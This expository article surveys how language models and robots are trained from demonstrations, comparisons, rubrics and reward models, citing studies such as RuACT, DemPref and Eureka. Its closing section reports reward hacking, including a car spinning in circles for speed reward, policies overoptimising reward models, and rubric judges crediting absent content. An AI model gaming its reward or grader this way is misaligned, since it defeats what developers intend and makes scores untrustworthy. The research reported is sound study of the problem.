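Developers usually train a language model on demonstrations first and then improve it with comparisons, rubrics or automatic checks. Supporters of this order think the methods serve different purposes, so neither can replace the other. In their view, demonstrations teach the model to make a reasonable attempt at the task. Scoring then makes the best of its attempts more likely, and some of these may be better than the demonstrations.

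### When every attempt fails

Scoring can only reinforce behaviour that appears in the replies being scored. Suppose a developer marks eight replies to the pupil who said 99, giving a weight of 3 to asking how the pupil got 99, 1 to leaving the pupil to find the answer, and 1 to a friendly tone. All eight replies are friendly, four leave the answer to the pupil, and none asks about the 99. The four that leave the answer to the pupil score (0 + 1 + 1)/5 = 0.4, and the others score (0 + 0 + 1)/5 = 0.2. The mean is 0.3 and the standard deviation is 0.1, so the advantages are +1 and −1. Training will make the model less likely to announce the answer, but it won't push the model towards asking about the 99, although that criterion carries three fifths of the weight.

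Raising the weight doesn't help. With a weight of 30 instead of 3, the scores would be 2/32 and 1/32, but the advantages would still be +1 and −1. A single success would help a great deal. If one of the four better replies also asked about the 99, its advantage under the original weights would be +2.5, compared with +0.1 for the other three and −0.7 for the rest.

*RuACT* (2026), from Zhejiang University and Huawei, measures how often a criterion gives the same result for every attempt at a question. During a 4-billion-parameter model's training on medical questions, all eight attempts failed a criterion in 25% of cases and all eight passed it in 36%. In about three fifths of cases, therefore, the criterion did not help rank the attempts.

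The researchers took 100 criteria that all eight attempts had failed and added each to the prompt. The model then met the criterion in 91% of attempts, compared with 1% without it and 3% with general advice. Making more attempts helped much less, with the model meeting 17% of such criteria at least once after 32 tries and 21% after 64. So the model was usually able to meet these criteria but hardly ever did so unprompted. As in Rezaei and colleagues' test, however, some criteria may have contained the answer.

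During training, *RuACT* adds up to three of the failed criteria as instructions to the prompt of a frozen copy of the model, which then writes one answer. If that answer scores higher overall than all eight ordinary attempts, the copy becomes the teacher for self-distillation on the best ordinary attempt. The method compares overall scores because an answer can satisfy a previously failed criterion and get worse in other ways. Only 45% of the guided answers passed this check.

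When every attempt passes a criterion, the method splits it into finer ones. For example, "friendly tone" might become "acknowledges the pupil's effort" and "avoids baby talk". The method keeps up to three new criteria that some attempts pass and others fail. The original criterion keeps half its weight and the new ones share the other half, so a reply that passes the original and one of two new criteria earns 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75 of the credit.

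The trained model averaged 59.1% on four medical and science benchmarks, compared with 56.5% after ordinary RL. The simpler remedy of discarding groups in which all attempts had the same total score did almost as well on the two medical benchmarks, averaging 47.8% against 48.2% for *RuACT*. Language models graded all the answers, so differences this small mean little.

The researchers also followed 931 criteria that the model had failed at the start. After training with the method, the model met 42.9% of them at least once in eight unaided attempts, compared with 35.0% after ordinary RL. Ordinary RL can therefore teach a model to meet many of these criteria, presumably because practice on other criteria changes what the model writes. The method's gains averaged 5.5 percentage points on criteria that the original model could meet when told about them, and only 1.1 points on those it couldn't.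 If a model can't do something even when told to, a rubric is of little use, and the developer probably needs a demonstration.

The need for demonstrations is clearest in models that don't yet follow instructions. Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, tried to train Llama-3.2-Vision-11B by RL alone on a card game in which the player combines four cards to make 24. Every run failed. The model rambled so much that the checking program couldn't find an answer. After some supervised fine-tuning, the model answered in the expected format and RL could improve it. The models that Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) trained in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* also earned little reward at first, so the team ran ten steps of supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions before starting RL.

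Too much fine-tuning can also make the later RL less effective. When Chu and colleagues started RL from a model they had fine-tuned for too long, it kept applying the rule from its training examples, and RL couldn't restore its ability to adapt to a different rule. Supporters of fine-tuning first therefore also have to say how long it should last.

### Why judging can be easier to learn than doing

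In the scoring step, training a reward model on human comparisons and then using it for RL often works better than training the policy directly on those comparisons, as DPO does. This is puzzling because the reward model can lose information from the comparisons but can't add any. The policy's new attempts add no information about human preferences either, because no person judges them. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) tries to explain why RL with a reward model still often does better.

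Under ideal conditions, both routes provably lead to the same policy. Any policy implies a reward, which is the sum of the log probabilities it gives to a reply's tokens.

Suppose the questioning reply and the one that announces 56 are the only possible replies, and ignore the starting model. If 73% of teachers prefer the question, the reward model learns to score it 1 point higher. RL then searches for the policy that maximizes expected reward plus a bonus for variety, and that policy produces the two replies in the ratio exp(1) to 1, or 73% to 27%. Direct training searches for a policy whose log probabilities for the two replies differ by 1, which is the same policy. The two methods lead to the same policy in general if the reward model and the policy can represent exactly the same rewards and training finds the best solution each time.

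In practice the results differed. Swamy and colleagues used Stiennon and colleagues' comparisons of Reddit summaries, and trained the policies and the reward model on the same data, starting from the same fine-tuned model. One policy learned directly from the comparisons. For the other, the fine-tuned model wrote 25 summaries of each post, the reward model ranked them, and the researchers applied DPO to the best and the worst. They kept the other settings the same, including the number of training steps. In GPT-4o's judgements, the policy trained with the reward model had a win rate 10 to 12 percentage points higher. A further round of this training, with no new human judgements, also improved a policy that had already learned directly from the comparisons.

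Swamy and colleagues tested several explanations. Nearly tripling the number of prompts made almost no difference, which suggests that the extra summaries did not help by making the best policy easier to find. The extra round still helped when all the summaries in the data came from one model, so the gain does not seem to depend on reward models making better use of varied data. Reward models that scored a whole summary predicted unseen preferences better than those that had to add up a score for each token, as a policy's implied reward does. This helps explain why they were better at judging new summaries, but not why they learned more from the same data.

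Swamy and colleagues favour the explanation that judging is often simpler than doing, so a model needs fewer examples to learn it. Researchers call this difference in difficulty a generation-verification gap. In the paper's example of a maze, a model may be able to learn what counts as success just by seeing some routes that reach the goal without crossing a wall, marked as better than anything else. To learn the way through directly, it needs to know which direction is best at every point. A reward model can learn a fairly simple standard, and RL then searches only among policies that do well by it. Direct training has to search among all policies, including many that would not do well by any simple standard.

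In the summarising task, a reward model much smaller than the policy picked the best of several summaries almost as well as one the same size as the policy. A much larger reward model did no better than the same-sized one. This suggests that the standard for a good summary is fairly simple.

If the explanation is right, the advantage should vanish where judging an output is as hard as producing it. Swamy and colleagues tested two such cases. In the first, they limited summaries to two words, and the reward model improved the win rate by about one point at most. In the second, they replaced people's preferences with ROUGE-L, which roughly counts how many words of a summary appear in the same order in a human-written one. A reward model could judge by that standard only if it had learned the human summary for each post, and a model that had learned the summary could also write it. The extra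 round brought no improvement in this case, although more direct training still raised the score slightly.

These results fit the prediction, but they may also arise because two-word summaries leave any method little room to improve. The explanation also implies that the advantage should vanish with unlimited data, since enough comparisons would settle what to write in every situation. The researchers saw no sign of this, as the gap stayed roughly constant from small fractions of the data up to the full set. They reply that the full set is probably still far too small, which may be true but makes this part of the explanation hard to test. They claim only to have found less evidence against their explanation than against the alternatives.

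They also prove that treating each demonstration as better than the model's own current attempt, as DITTO does, has no advantage over supervised fine-tuning when the loss is linear. On average, the two methods change the model in exactly the same way. The proof doesn't cover DITTO itself, which uses DPO's nonlinear loss.

Short fiction seems to have a generation-verification gap too. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) had a model write several stories for a prompt, compare every pair and choose the story that won most often. GPT-5.2 preferred the chosen stories to ones written in a single try more than half the time, even when the model had chosen from only two. The margin grew with the number of stories and was larger for a model with 8 billion parameters than for one with 4 billion. However, GPT-5.2 may share some of the smaller models' preferences, which would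 make them look like better judges than they are.

The researchers then trained the smaller model on its own judgements. A frozen copy of the model compared the stories in each group on one criterion at a time, and a story's reward was the share of comparisons it won. Every 100 training steps, a new criterion took half the weight and the earlier ones split the other half equally. People preferred the trained model's stories to the original model's 70.5% of the time. In tests judged by GPT-5.2, the win rate reached about 75%, compared with a plateau of 55% to 65% when training used a fixed rubric.

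Motwani and colleagues trained a model without new demonstrations or a stronger judge, so the model's ability to judge was enough to improve its writing. But the model could already follow instructions and write a passable story before this training. Their result shows what scoring can add after demonstrations, and gives little evidence about whether scoring could replace them.

### Memorising and generalising

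Another argument for a scoring step is that a model trained by imitation may memorize the training examples without learning the skill behind them. Chu and colleagues tested this by changing the rules after training. In a card game, jacks, queens and kings counted as 10 during training and as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In a navigation task, the model learned to give compass directions and then had to use commands such as "left" and "slightly right". They stated the new rules in the prompt. They also changed the tasks' appearance, using red cards instead of black ones and routes in cities other than New York.

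The table shows accuracy after each change. Both methods started from the same lightly fine-tuned model and used equal amounts of computing. The second row counts single steps of a route.

| What changed | Starting model | More supervised fine-tuning | RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values of the face cards, cards described in text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Names of the directions, streets described in text | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
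| Colour of the cards, shown as images | 23.6% | 13.7% | 41.2% |
| City, shown as images | 16.7% | 11.1% | 77.8% |

Further imitation made the model worse in every row, and RL made it better. But in the card game, much of RL's benefit depended on letting the model revise its answer after a program checked it. RL raised accuracy on the new card values by 6.0 points with ten checks per problem, but by only 0.5 points with one. Practice at correcting mistakes may therefore matter as much as the reward.

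Lin and colleagues found that the fine-tuned models had often kept the skill but ignored the new instructions. They tested this with the card game and Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. A model fine-tuned with the commands "up", "down", "left" and "right" solved none of the puzzles when the prompt renamed the commands. When the prompt used the new names but the researchers scored the answers by the old ones, it solved 93%. The model could still play, but it had learned to disregard the instructions because they had never varied in training.

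They solved this by varying the instructions in the demonstrations, for example by giving the four commands random names each time. They also added worked reasoning for harder puzzles. The table shows results for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model.

| Test | Fine-tuning on answers alone | Fine-tuning with varied instructions and reasoning | RL after brief fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban, commands renamed as letters | 0% | 97% | 76% |
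| Sokoban, larger grid and two boxes | 19% | 40% | 10% |
| Cards, jack, queen and king worth 11, 12 and 13 | 6% | 89% | 80% |
| Cards, five instead of four | 0% | 29% | 22% |

RL beat fine-tuning in one important case, scoring 37% to 23% with a Llama model that had to use five cards. But RL was also a weak baseline in some of the other tests. The Llama model trained by RL solved only 43% of Sokoban puzzles even under the original rules, so RL hadn't taught it the game properly.

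Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, object that earlier comparisons gave RL more to learn from. They trained models on mathematics and tested them on twelve other kinds of reasoning task. RL, which used eight attempts at each problem, raised the average score on those tasks from 33.8 to 43.8. Fine-tuning on only one correct solution per problem worked about as well for mathematics but carried over less to the other tasks.

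When Hou and colleagues fine-tuned a model on about 39,000 correct solutions, as many as RL had produced, it almost matched RL on the other tasks. Adding some 98,000 attempts with wrong final answers made it match RL, perhaps because many contained useful steps. The best mixture of examples beat RL. Larger sets also covered more of the rarer ways to solve a problem, and models trained on them used those methods more often on new tasks.

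Varied data can therefore provide much of the benefit that researchers had credited to RL. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) also focuses on data, and proposes filtering the fine-tuning examples to narrow the generalization gap in models that handle images.

But the successful demonstrations in both of these studies came largely from models trained by RL. Lin and colleagues collected worked reasoning from a model they had already trained by RL on the same puzzles, and kept only the correct solutions. In Hou and colleagues' best mixture, 90% of the examples came from the model trained by RL. Supervised fine-tuning can evidently pass on what a model learned through RL, but neither study shows that copying human experts would generalise as well.

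### How developers combine the signals

OpenAI made this order widely known with InstructGPT in 2022. Contractors wrote example answers to about 13,000 prompts, and OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 on them. For about 33,000 prompts, contractors then ranked between four and nine of the model's answers. Ranking nine answers gives 9 × 8/2 = 36 pairwise comparisons and takes less work than judging each pair separately. OpenAI trained a reward model on the rankings and used it for reinforcement learning on about 31,000 prompts. Raters preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

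In 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek appeared to show that the first step was unnecessary when its experimental model R1-Zero learned to reason through RL with automatic checks and no supervised fine-tuning. Chu and colleagues say this doesn't contradict their failed runs, because DeepSeek began with a different model. R1-Zero had also done plenty of imitation before RL began. *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* points out that pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next token of existing text, is a form of imitation learning. Large text collections include many worked solutions, so a strong pretrained model may already solve some problems by copying how people write about them.

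DeepSeek put a few thousand worked examples back at the start of training for the released version, R1, because R1-Zero's reasoning had been hard to read and sometimes mixed languages. After a round of RL, DeepSeek returned to demonstrations, fine-tuning on about 600,000 of the model's own successful reasoning examples and about 200,000 examples of other tasks. A last round of RL used automatic checks for reasoning and reward models for general requests.

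Other developers also combined the signals within the scoring step. In 2025, Alibaba began training its largest Qwen3 models with worked reasoning. The final round of RL used automatic rules, a judge that compared attempts with reference answers, and a reward model trained on human preferences. Moonshot AI had its Kimi K2 model compare its own answers using written rubrics, alongside automatic checks. These recipes support the view that the signals do different jobs, but they are weaker evidence for any particular order, because developers seldom publish what happens when they omit or move a stage.

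### Buying finished work

Developers pay experts for each of these signals. Surge AI's experts write rubrics, and OpenAI's contractors rate and criticise replies. OpenAI and the training-data company Handshake AI have also asked contractors to upload real work from past and current jobs, according to Wired reporting summarised by the Greek news site Liberal.gr. In a presentation, OpenAI reportedly asks them to describe the task and supply the actual file, such as a Word document, a spreadsheet or a code repository, not a summary. AI companies hope such data will help their models automate more office work.

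A finished spreadsheet could serve as a demonstration for supervised fine-tuning or as a reference answer for writing a rubric. But it doesn't record the versions its author abandoned or the questions they asked a colleague. A model would have to learn those steps on its own, perhaps through RL.

OpenAI reportedly tells contractors to remove confidential and personal information before uploading their work, and directs them to a ChatGPT tool called "Superstar Scrubbing". Evan Brown, an intellectual property lawyer, told Wired that AI laboratories take a great risk with this approach because they must trust contractors to decide what is confidential. Removing the client's name and circumstances may also remove the reasons the expert did the work that way.

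## Physical skills and games

Most adults can fold a towel in a few seconds, and it is easy to describe the result. The corners meet, the edges line up and the cloth lies flat. A judge could score a photograph of the towel against those criteria, but they don't describe the movement needed to fold it. The robot's fingers have to close on one layer of cloth, grip it tightly enough to lift it and let go at the right moment. If the robot's arm has seven joints and each receives ten motor commands a second, a 20-second fold takes 7 × 10 × 20 = 1,400 commands. Small errors matter, because a gripper that closes a few millimetres too high picks up nothing.

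A robot arm could learn the movement through RL if some of its early attempts succeeded, but an arm that starts with random movements almost never folds anything. Practice on a real robot is also slow and can endanger people nearby.

Engineers can reward partial progress instead, but a robot may then earn the reward in a way they didn't intend. *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (Palan, Landolfi and colleagues, 2019) cites a simulated robot that was supposed to slide a block across a table but learned to slide the table itself, and a simulated car that earned its reward for high speed by spinning in circles.

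### Steering the arm

Demonstrating the task avoids these problems if the person can control the robot. In remote control, or teleoperation, the person steers the robot with a keyboard, a joystick or a virtual-reality headset while a computer records its movements. Many of these devices have fewer controls than the robot has joints, so people find them unintuitive. In kinesthetic guidance, the person instead takes hold of the robot's arm and moves it through the task.

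Guiding a robot arm by hand also has limits. *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Mehta and Losey, 2022) gives the example of a teacher who can't reach the far side of a table. Every demonstration stops short of the goal, and collecting more won't help. The teacher could still watch two attempts and tell which one got closer.

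Even a skilful demonstration may not show how people want the system to behave. Palan and colleagues cite research in which people didn't want a self-driving car to drive as aggressively as they did. A car trained to copy them would reproduce a habit they dislike as passengers. A policy that copies good driving can still suffer from compounding error once it encounters situations outside its training data.

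### Choices that reveal a reward

If each kind of feedback fails in its own way, a developer may want to combine them. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, offer a common framework for this. They treat everything a person does to teach a robot as a choice from a set of options, and assume that people usually choose options with a higher reward. The chance of choosing option c is

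P(c) = exp(β · r(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(β · r(ψ(c′))),

where the sum covers all the options c′. The function ψ translates an option into a robot movement, r is the reward of that movement, and β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. With two options and β = 1, this is the Bradley-Terry formula for comparisons. If the options are all the movements the robot could make, it becomes the maximum-entropy model of demonstrations.

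| Feedback | What the person could have chosen | Movement the choice stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Either of two clips | The one in the chosen clip |
| Demonstration | Any movement of the robot | The one demonstrated |
| Correction | Any push on the arm | The robot's path, bent smoothly to pass through the new point |
| Switching off | Pressing the button or doing nothing | The movement so far, then standing still |
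| Spoken instruction | Any instruction | Any movement that fits the words |
| Hand-written reward | Any reward formula | Whatever the robot would do under that formula |

Suppose a robot carries a cup of coffee over a laptop and someone switches it off. One possible reward treats the laptop as unimportant, so carrying on is worth 2 and stopping is worth 0. Another penalises the risk to the laptop, so carrying on is worth −2 and stopping is again worth 0. If β is 1, the chance that the person presses the button is

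1 / (1 + exp(2)) = 0.12 under the first reward, and 1 / (1 + exp(−2)) = 0.88 under the second.

If the two rewards seemed equally likely beforehand, the second now has a probability of 0.88. With a β of 0.1, which describes someone who presses buttons almost at random, the second reward's probability rises only to 0.55. One press therefore works like a comparison between two movements, even though the person wasn't asked to compare them.

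A demonstration usually rules out more possible reward functions than a comparison does. In one illustration, a robot has to cross a room with a rug in it. If a person compares two clips that both end at the goal, and only one crosses the rug, the choice shows only their preference about the rug. A demonstration also shows that the goal matters, because the person chose that path over all the paths that never reach the goal.

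That extra information depends on a guess about what the person could have done. If a volunteer steers a robot arm in jerks because the keyboard allows nothing smoother, a method that counts smooth paths among the options will infer that the volunteer rejected them. Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that a wrong guess about the options can worsen the estimate of the reward. Comparisons avoid this problem because the person sees both options.

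The framework also treats a hand-written reward as evidence of what its author wants rather than a definition of it. The same reasoning could apply to a rubric. If whoever wrote a tutoring rubric never thought about replies that give away the answer, the lack of a penalty is only weak evidence that such replies are acceptable.

*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) applies this approach to demonstrations, comparisons and the off switch. It treats a demonstration as a series of choices, one for each action, and includes the rewards that can follow an action in that action's value. The method also selects feedback from several environments, because behaviour in one environment may fit many reward functions that behaviour in another would rule out.

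### One demonstration and fifteen comparisons

Palan and colleagues had already combined two kinds of feedback in a method called DemPref. It assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of features, such as the robot hand's distance from its goal, height above the table and distance from an obstacle. This sum has the same form as a rubric score, except that programs measure the features and the person's behaviour determines the weights.

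DemPref first uses demonstrations to make a rough estimate of the weights. It then asks the person to choose between pairs of movements, selected to narrow down the estimate, and updates the weights after each answer. The researchers expected demonstrations to be more informative than comparisons but less accurate, so they used demonstrations for the initial estimate, where errors would do less harm, and comparisons to refine it.

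The tests used simulations of driving, a moon landing and a robot arm, with programs in place of people. The table shows how many comparisons the method needed to reach the same accuracy with and without a demonstration.

| Task | With one demonstration | Without a demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| Driving | 10 | 30 |
| Moon landing | 10 | 35 |
| Robot arm | 10 | 20 |

More demonstrations didn't always help. On the robot arm, three demonstrations gave worse results than one, though better than none. Palan and colleagues attribute this to the quality of the demonstrations, since the arm is harder to control than the car or the lander. A planning program produced these demonstrations, so if they're right, human clumsiness isn't the only source of the difficulty.

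The researchers then asked 15 people to train a real robot arm with seven joints to get its hand close to a goal while staying low and avoiding a block. Each person used both inverse reinforcement learning, with five demonstrations, and DemPref, with one demonstration and 15 comparisons. The researchers chose these amounts because they gave similar accuracy with a simulated user. Participants gave the demonstrations by steering the arm with a keyboard. The researchers then trained a policy in simulation on the reward each method had learned, and the participants watched the real arm perform in a new layout.

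Participants thought the arm trained with DemPref did the task better, and they would rather use that method again. Both results were statistically significant (p = 0.0201 for each). Many had struggled to steer the arm, and one wrote "I had a hard time controlling the robot". The study fits the idea that comparisons help people who can't demonstrate well, but it doesn't test that idea directly, because the researchers didn't report separate results for those who struggled. Also, no one trained the arm with comparisons alone.

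Besides being poorly steered, the demonstrations in several cases led inverse reinforcement learning to give too much weight to avoiding the block. When the block was closer to the arm in the new layout, the arm didn't try to reach the goal. Palan and colleagues expect that better features and more varied training layouts would fix this, but DemPref had this problem much less under the same conditions.

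DemPref wasn't clearly easier to use (p = 0.297). The computer took about 45 seconds to produce each pair of movements, so participants waited more than 11 minutes for 15 pairs. One participant also found it hard to work out what they were being asked.

### Which feedback to collect first

Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020) report the same 15-person study in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, and prove that collecting demonstrations before comparisons yields at least as much information as collecting them afterward. A demonstration provides the same information whenever it arrives, but the robot can ask better questions once it has seen one.

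The proof assumes that people choose according to the noisy-choice formula and that the later questions are at least as informative as questions chosen without the demonstration. In practice the robot picks one question at a time, which the researchers acknowledge doesn't guarantee the best sequence. Their simulations still support the theorem. Across 100 randomly chosen rewards in each of four tasks, starting with the demonstration gave estimates that were consistently but only slightly better. Leaving the demonstration out did much more harm, especially when there were few comparisons.

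The choice of questions matters too. The 2019 version of DemPref looked for pairs in which either answer seemed equally likely. Two identical movements meet that condition perfectly, and the answer reveals nothing. Bıyık and colleagues therefore subtract the person's own uncertainty:

information gained = uncertainty about the answer − average uncertainty if the reward were known.

Suppose a self-driving car has to find out whether its owner likes to merge slowly or quickly, and both seem equally likely. If it offers merges at 24.9 and 25.1 miles an hour, even someone who knows the owner's taste could predict the answer only half the time, so the gain is 1 − 1 = 0 bits. If it offers a slow merge and a fast one, and the owner picks the preferred kind 90% of the time, the gain is 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits. In tests with 15 people on two simulated tasks and 12 on the real arm, participants found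 questions chosen this way easier to answer. The formula also suggests stopping when answering the best remaining question would take more effort than the answer is worth.

### A feature missing from the list

DemPref can learn only the weights of features that someone has already programmed. Mehta and Losey tested what happens when relevant features are missing. They paired a real robot arm with 500 simulated people, who differed in how much weight they put on the arm's distance from a bowl, its height above the table and its distance from a ball. Each simulated person gave one demonstration followed by ten comparisons.

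When DemPref had all three features, it learned the task better than Mehta and Losey's new method. When one feature was missing, DemPref got worse as it received more comparisons. For example, suppose a person likes the arm to stay low but cares most about keeping it away from the ball. If the higher of two movements avoids the ball and the lower one nearly hits it, the person picks the higher one. Without a feature for the ball, DemPref can only attribute the choice to height, so it wrongly learns that the person likes the arm high.

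The same thing could happen with a rubric whose weights come from people's choices. If a tutoring rubric covered only kindness and sounding human, and teachers preferred replies that ask questions, the weights would shift towards whichever of the two happened to accompany the questions. Collecting more choices would make the developer more confident in the wrong weights. Comparisons can correct poorly estimated weights, but they can't make up for a missing criterion unless the learner can represent it.

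Mehta and Losey's method trains small neural networks to score the robot's positions directly, without using a list. For each demonstration, it creates slightly distorted copies of the movement and trains the networks to score the original higher. It treats corrections in a similar way, and uses the Bradley-Terry formula to learn from comparisons. It trains three networks separately, and the robot asks about pairs of movements on which the networks disagree.

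In another study, 15 people guided a robot arm by hand to teach it to carry a cup close to a table, keep its distance from the person, or scoop and pour. Five people taught each task, and each tried four methods with six pieces of feedback per method. The new method used two demonstrations, two corrections and two comparisons. It beat adversarial inverse reinforcement learning and an earlier method for Atari games on all three tasks, but beat behaviour cloning only on keeping a distance. Participants didn't find it easier to give feedback this way. Six pieces of feedback is also very little for the rival methods, which might do better with more.

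Where a complete list of features exists, then, using it makes learning faster. A developer who can't be sure the list is complete has to accept slower learning for a chance to discover what is missing.

### Games in which success is hard to find

An Atari game's score defines the goal exactly, but the goal can still be hard to reach. In Montezuma's Revenge, the player has to climb ladders and jump over a skull to reach a key before earning any points, and random play almost never reaches the key.

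In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), Ibarz, Leike and colleagues studied nine games and hid the score from the learner. They first trained a policy to imitate a human player. An annotator then compared clips of the policy's play, each about 1.7 seconds long, and the researchers trained a reward model for RL on these comparisons. In most experiments the annotator was a program that chose the clip with the higher true score.

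With comparisons alone, the learner made no progress in Montezuma's Revenge or Private Eye, which both require a long search. Annotators have no useful basis for choosing between clips of aimless wandering. Hopper's first attempts at a backflip presumably differed more, so annotators could reward the ones that rotated furthest. Adding demonstrations let the Atari learner reach parts of the game where comparisons could guide it.

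Across the games, demonstrations also typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of performance. On Q\*bert, where Christiano and colleagues' learner had never beaten the first level, 1,100 comparisons with demonstrations worked better than 6,800 without them. A fifth of the demonstrations, usually a single game, was enough for a clear improvement.

The demonstrator's skill mattered less in games where success was easy to find. In the racing game Enduro, the human player was relatively poor and the demonstrations hurt performance, but the learner surpassed human performance with every combination of feedback that included comparisons. Comparisons helped the learner improve on imitation in most of the games. The paper's abstract gives the number as seven, but its results section excludes only Private Eye, which implies eight.

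In Private Eye, adding comparisons to imitation learning made the learner much worse. This did not happen when the researchers also generated extra comparisons automatically, assuming that any clip from a demonstration was better than a clip of the policy's early play. DITTO later used a similar assumption about a person's writing.

### Large demonstration sets, then practice

Robot developers have since collected demonstrations on a much larger scale. In 2024 the company Physical Intelligence introduced π0, a model that generates robot movements from camera images, the positions of the robot's joints and a written instruction. The company trained it on more than 10,000 hours of robot data covering 68 tasks and seven types of robot. The model learns how to perform tasks from the demonstrations and uses the instruction to determine which task to do.

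In November 2025 the company reported that practice had improved a later model, π\*0.6. Robots attempted tasks such as folding laundry, assembling boxes and making espresso, while people took over by remote control to correct some of their mistakes. A second network learned to predict how close each attempt was to success, and the developers used its predictions to train π\*0.6 to favour actions that brought success closer. On some of the hardest tasks, this training more than doubled the work done per hour and roughly halved the failure rate.

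A company ran these tests on its own system, but they illustrate how the two signals can be combined. After the system had trained on demonstrations, the practice stage required only a judgment of whether each attempt had succeeded.

Written goals can do more in simulation, where a robot can fail millions of times with little harm. In *Eureka*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-4 a task description and the simulator's source code, and had it write reward functions as programs. Each program could use exact values that are hard to measure in a real room, such as an object's speed and angle. The researchers trained a policy on each reward, reported the results to GPT-4 and asked for improved versions.

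The resulting rewards beat ones written by human experts on 83% of 29 simulated tasks, with an average improvement of 52%. With training in stages, a simulated hand also learned to spin a pen, a skill that few people could demonstrate by steering a robot hand. These results qualify the usual argument that words can't convey physical skill, since a language model can turn a physical goal into a usable formula if the simulator measures the right things and the learner can practise enough. *Eureka* used a separate measure of success on each task to select the best reward, so somebody still had to specify what counted as success. A policy that works in simulation may also fail on real cloth, whose folds and friction are hard to simulate accurately.

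### What the cameras miss

The roboticist Rodney Brooks objects that demonstrations leave out much of the skill. In his September 2025 essay *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, he criticises companies that hope to teach robots to use their hands from video and from remote control without touch. A video shows where the fingers went but not how hard they pressed. A human hand has about 17,000 receptors for light touch, which people use to notice that a glass is starting to slip and tighten their grip before they see it move.

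Remote control records the robot's actual movements, but the operator often has to judge contact by sight. An operator who can't feel the cloth may squeeze harder or move more slowly than necessary, and the robot learns to do the same. More hours of such data would cover more objects and rooms but would still lack information about touch.

The laundry and espresso results suggest that robots can do a lot without a humanlike sense of touch, since cameras can often show that cloth has slipped or a cup has tilted. Practice may also make up for some of what the demonstrations lack, because a grip that is too weak fails whether or not the robot can feel it. But a policy can't respond to pressure it can't sense, so the objection is strongest for tasks where the fingers hide the contact from view, such as finding a key in a pocket or threading a nut onto a bolt behind a panel.

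Scoring from video has the same weakness. A person comparing two clips, or a judge applying a rubric to them, can't see how hard the gripper squeezed unless something bends or breaks. Comparisons can include touch when the person making them has felt both attempts. Bıyık also worked on leg exoskeletons, whose wearers can feel which of two ways of walking is more comfortable, even if they couldn't demonstrate it or describe the difference.

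## What goes wrong when each signal is optimised hard

A simulated car rewarded for speed spun in circles, which satisfied its reward formula exactly. Language models can fail in a similar way, because a reward model or rubric only approximates what people want and long training favours whatever raises the score most easily. A model trained on demonstrations has no score to inflate, but it can learn an expert's style without the expert's knowledge.

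### Reward models: quality rises, then falls

It would cost too much to have people judge a policy at every stage of training, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human raters. They trained other reward models on its choices and optimised policies against those. The trained models' scores kept climbing, while the gold score rose and then fell. For RL, the gold score followed the curve

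R(d) = d(α − β log d),

where d measures how far the policy has moved from its starting point (the square root of a quantity called the KL divergence), and α and β are constants. The curve peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1). If α is 1 and β is 0.4, the peak comes at d = 4.5, with a gold score of 1.8. By d = 8 the score has fallen to 1.3, and at d = 12.2 it is back to zero. Whatever the constants, a policy that moves about 2.7 times as far as the best distance loses everything it gained.

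In these experiments β changed smoothly with the size of the reward model, so the researchers could predict the height of the peak. They also varied the number of comparisons, but *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that they found no explicit law for its effect. A developer with 50,000 comparisons therefore couldn't use their results to work out how far to optimise.

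DPO has no separate reward model, but *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same curve fits DPO and similar methods, with GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold score. Correcting for length didn't stop the decline and may have made it worse. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, the decline can begin before training has gone through the data once. It also appears when a developer only picks the highest-scoring of many answers.

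A reward model can predict raters' choices well and still fail in this way. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains that it must also score accurately the outputs that optimisation leads to, and the raters may have seen few of those. In one case from *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026), a reward model had learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies, so a tutor model trained on it might apologise to every pupil.

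Collecting new comparisons during training helps, as it did for the Pong agent that kept repeating one rally, but it is slow and expensive. Developers can also lower the reward wherever the reward model's estimate is uncertain. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* proposes updating the reward model with information from the policy's internal states, which differ when the policy exploits the reward.

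### Weak judges and weak rubrics

A rubric score can mislead because the judge credits an answer with something it doesn't contain, or because the rubric omits something important. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) separated these causes in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and science questions, using either GPT-4o-mini or the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. To test the judge, they had a panel of three stronger models mark the same answers with the same rubrics. To test the rubrics, they had the panel compare answers both using the rubrics and without using them.

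When GPT-4o-mini was the training judge on medical questions, the share of its newly credited criteria that the whole panel rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training. With the stronger judge, the share stayed between 15% and 21%. The weaker judge made about seven times as many of these errors, but both judges made the same kinds in similar proportions. They gave full credit when an answer met only half of a two-part requirement, inferred statements that the answer never made, or accepted a related idea in place of the right one.

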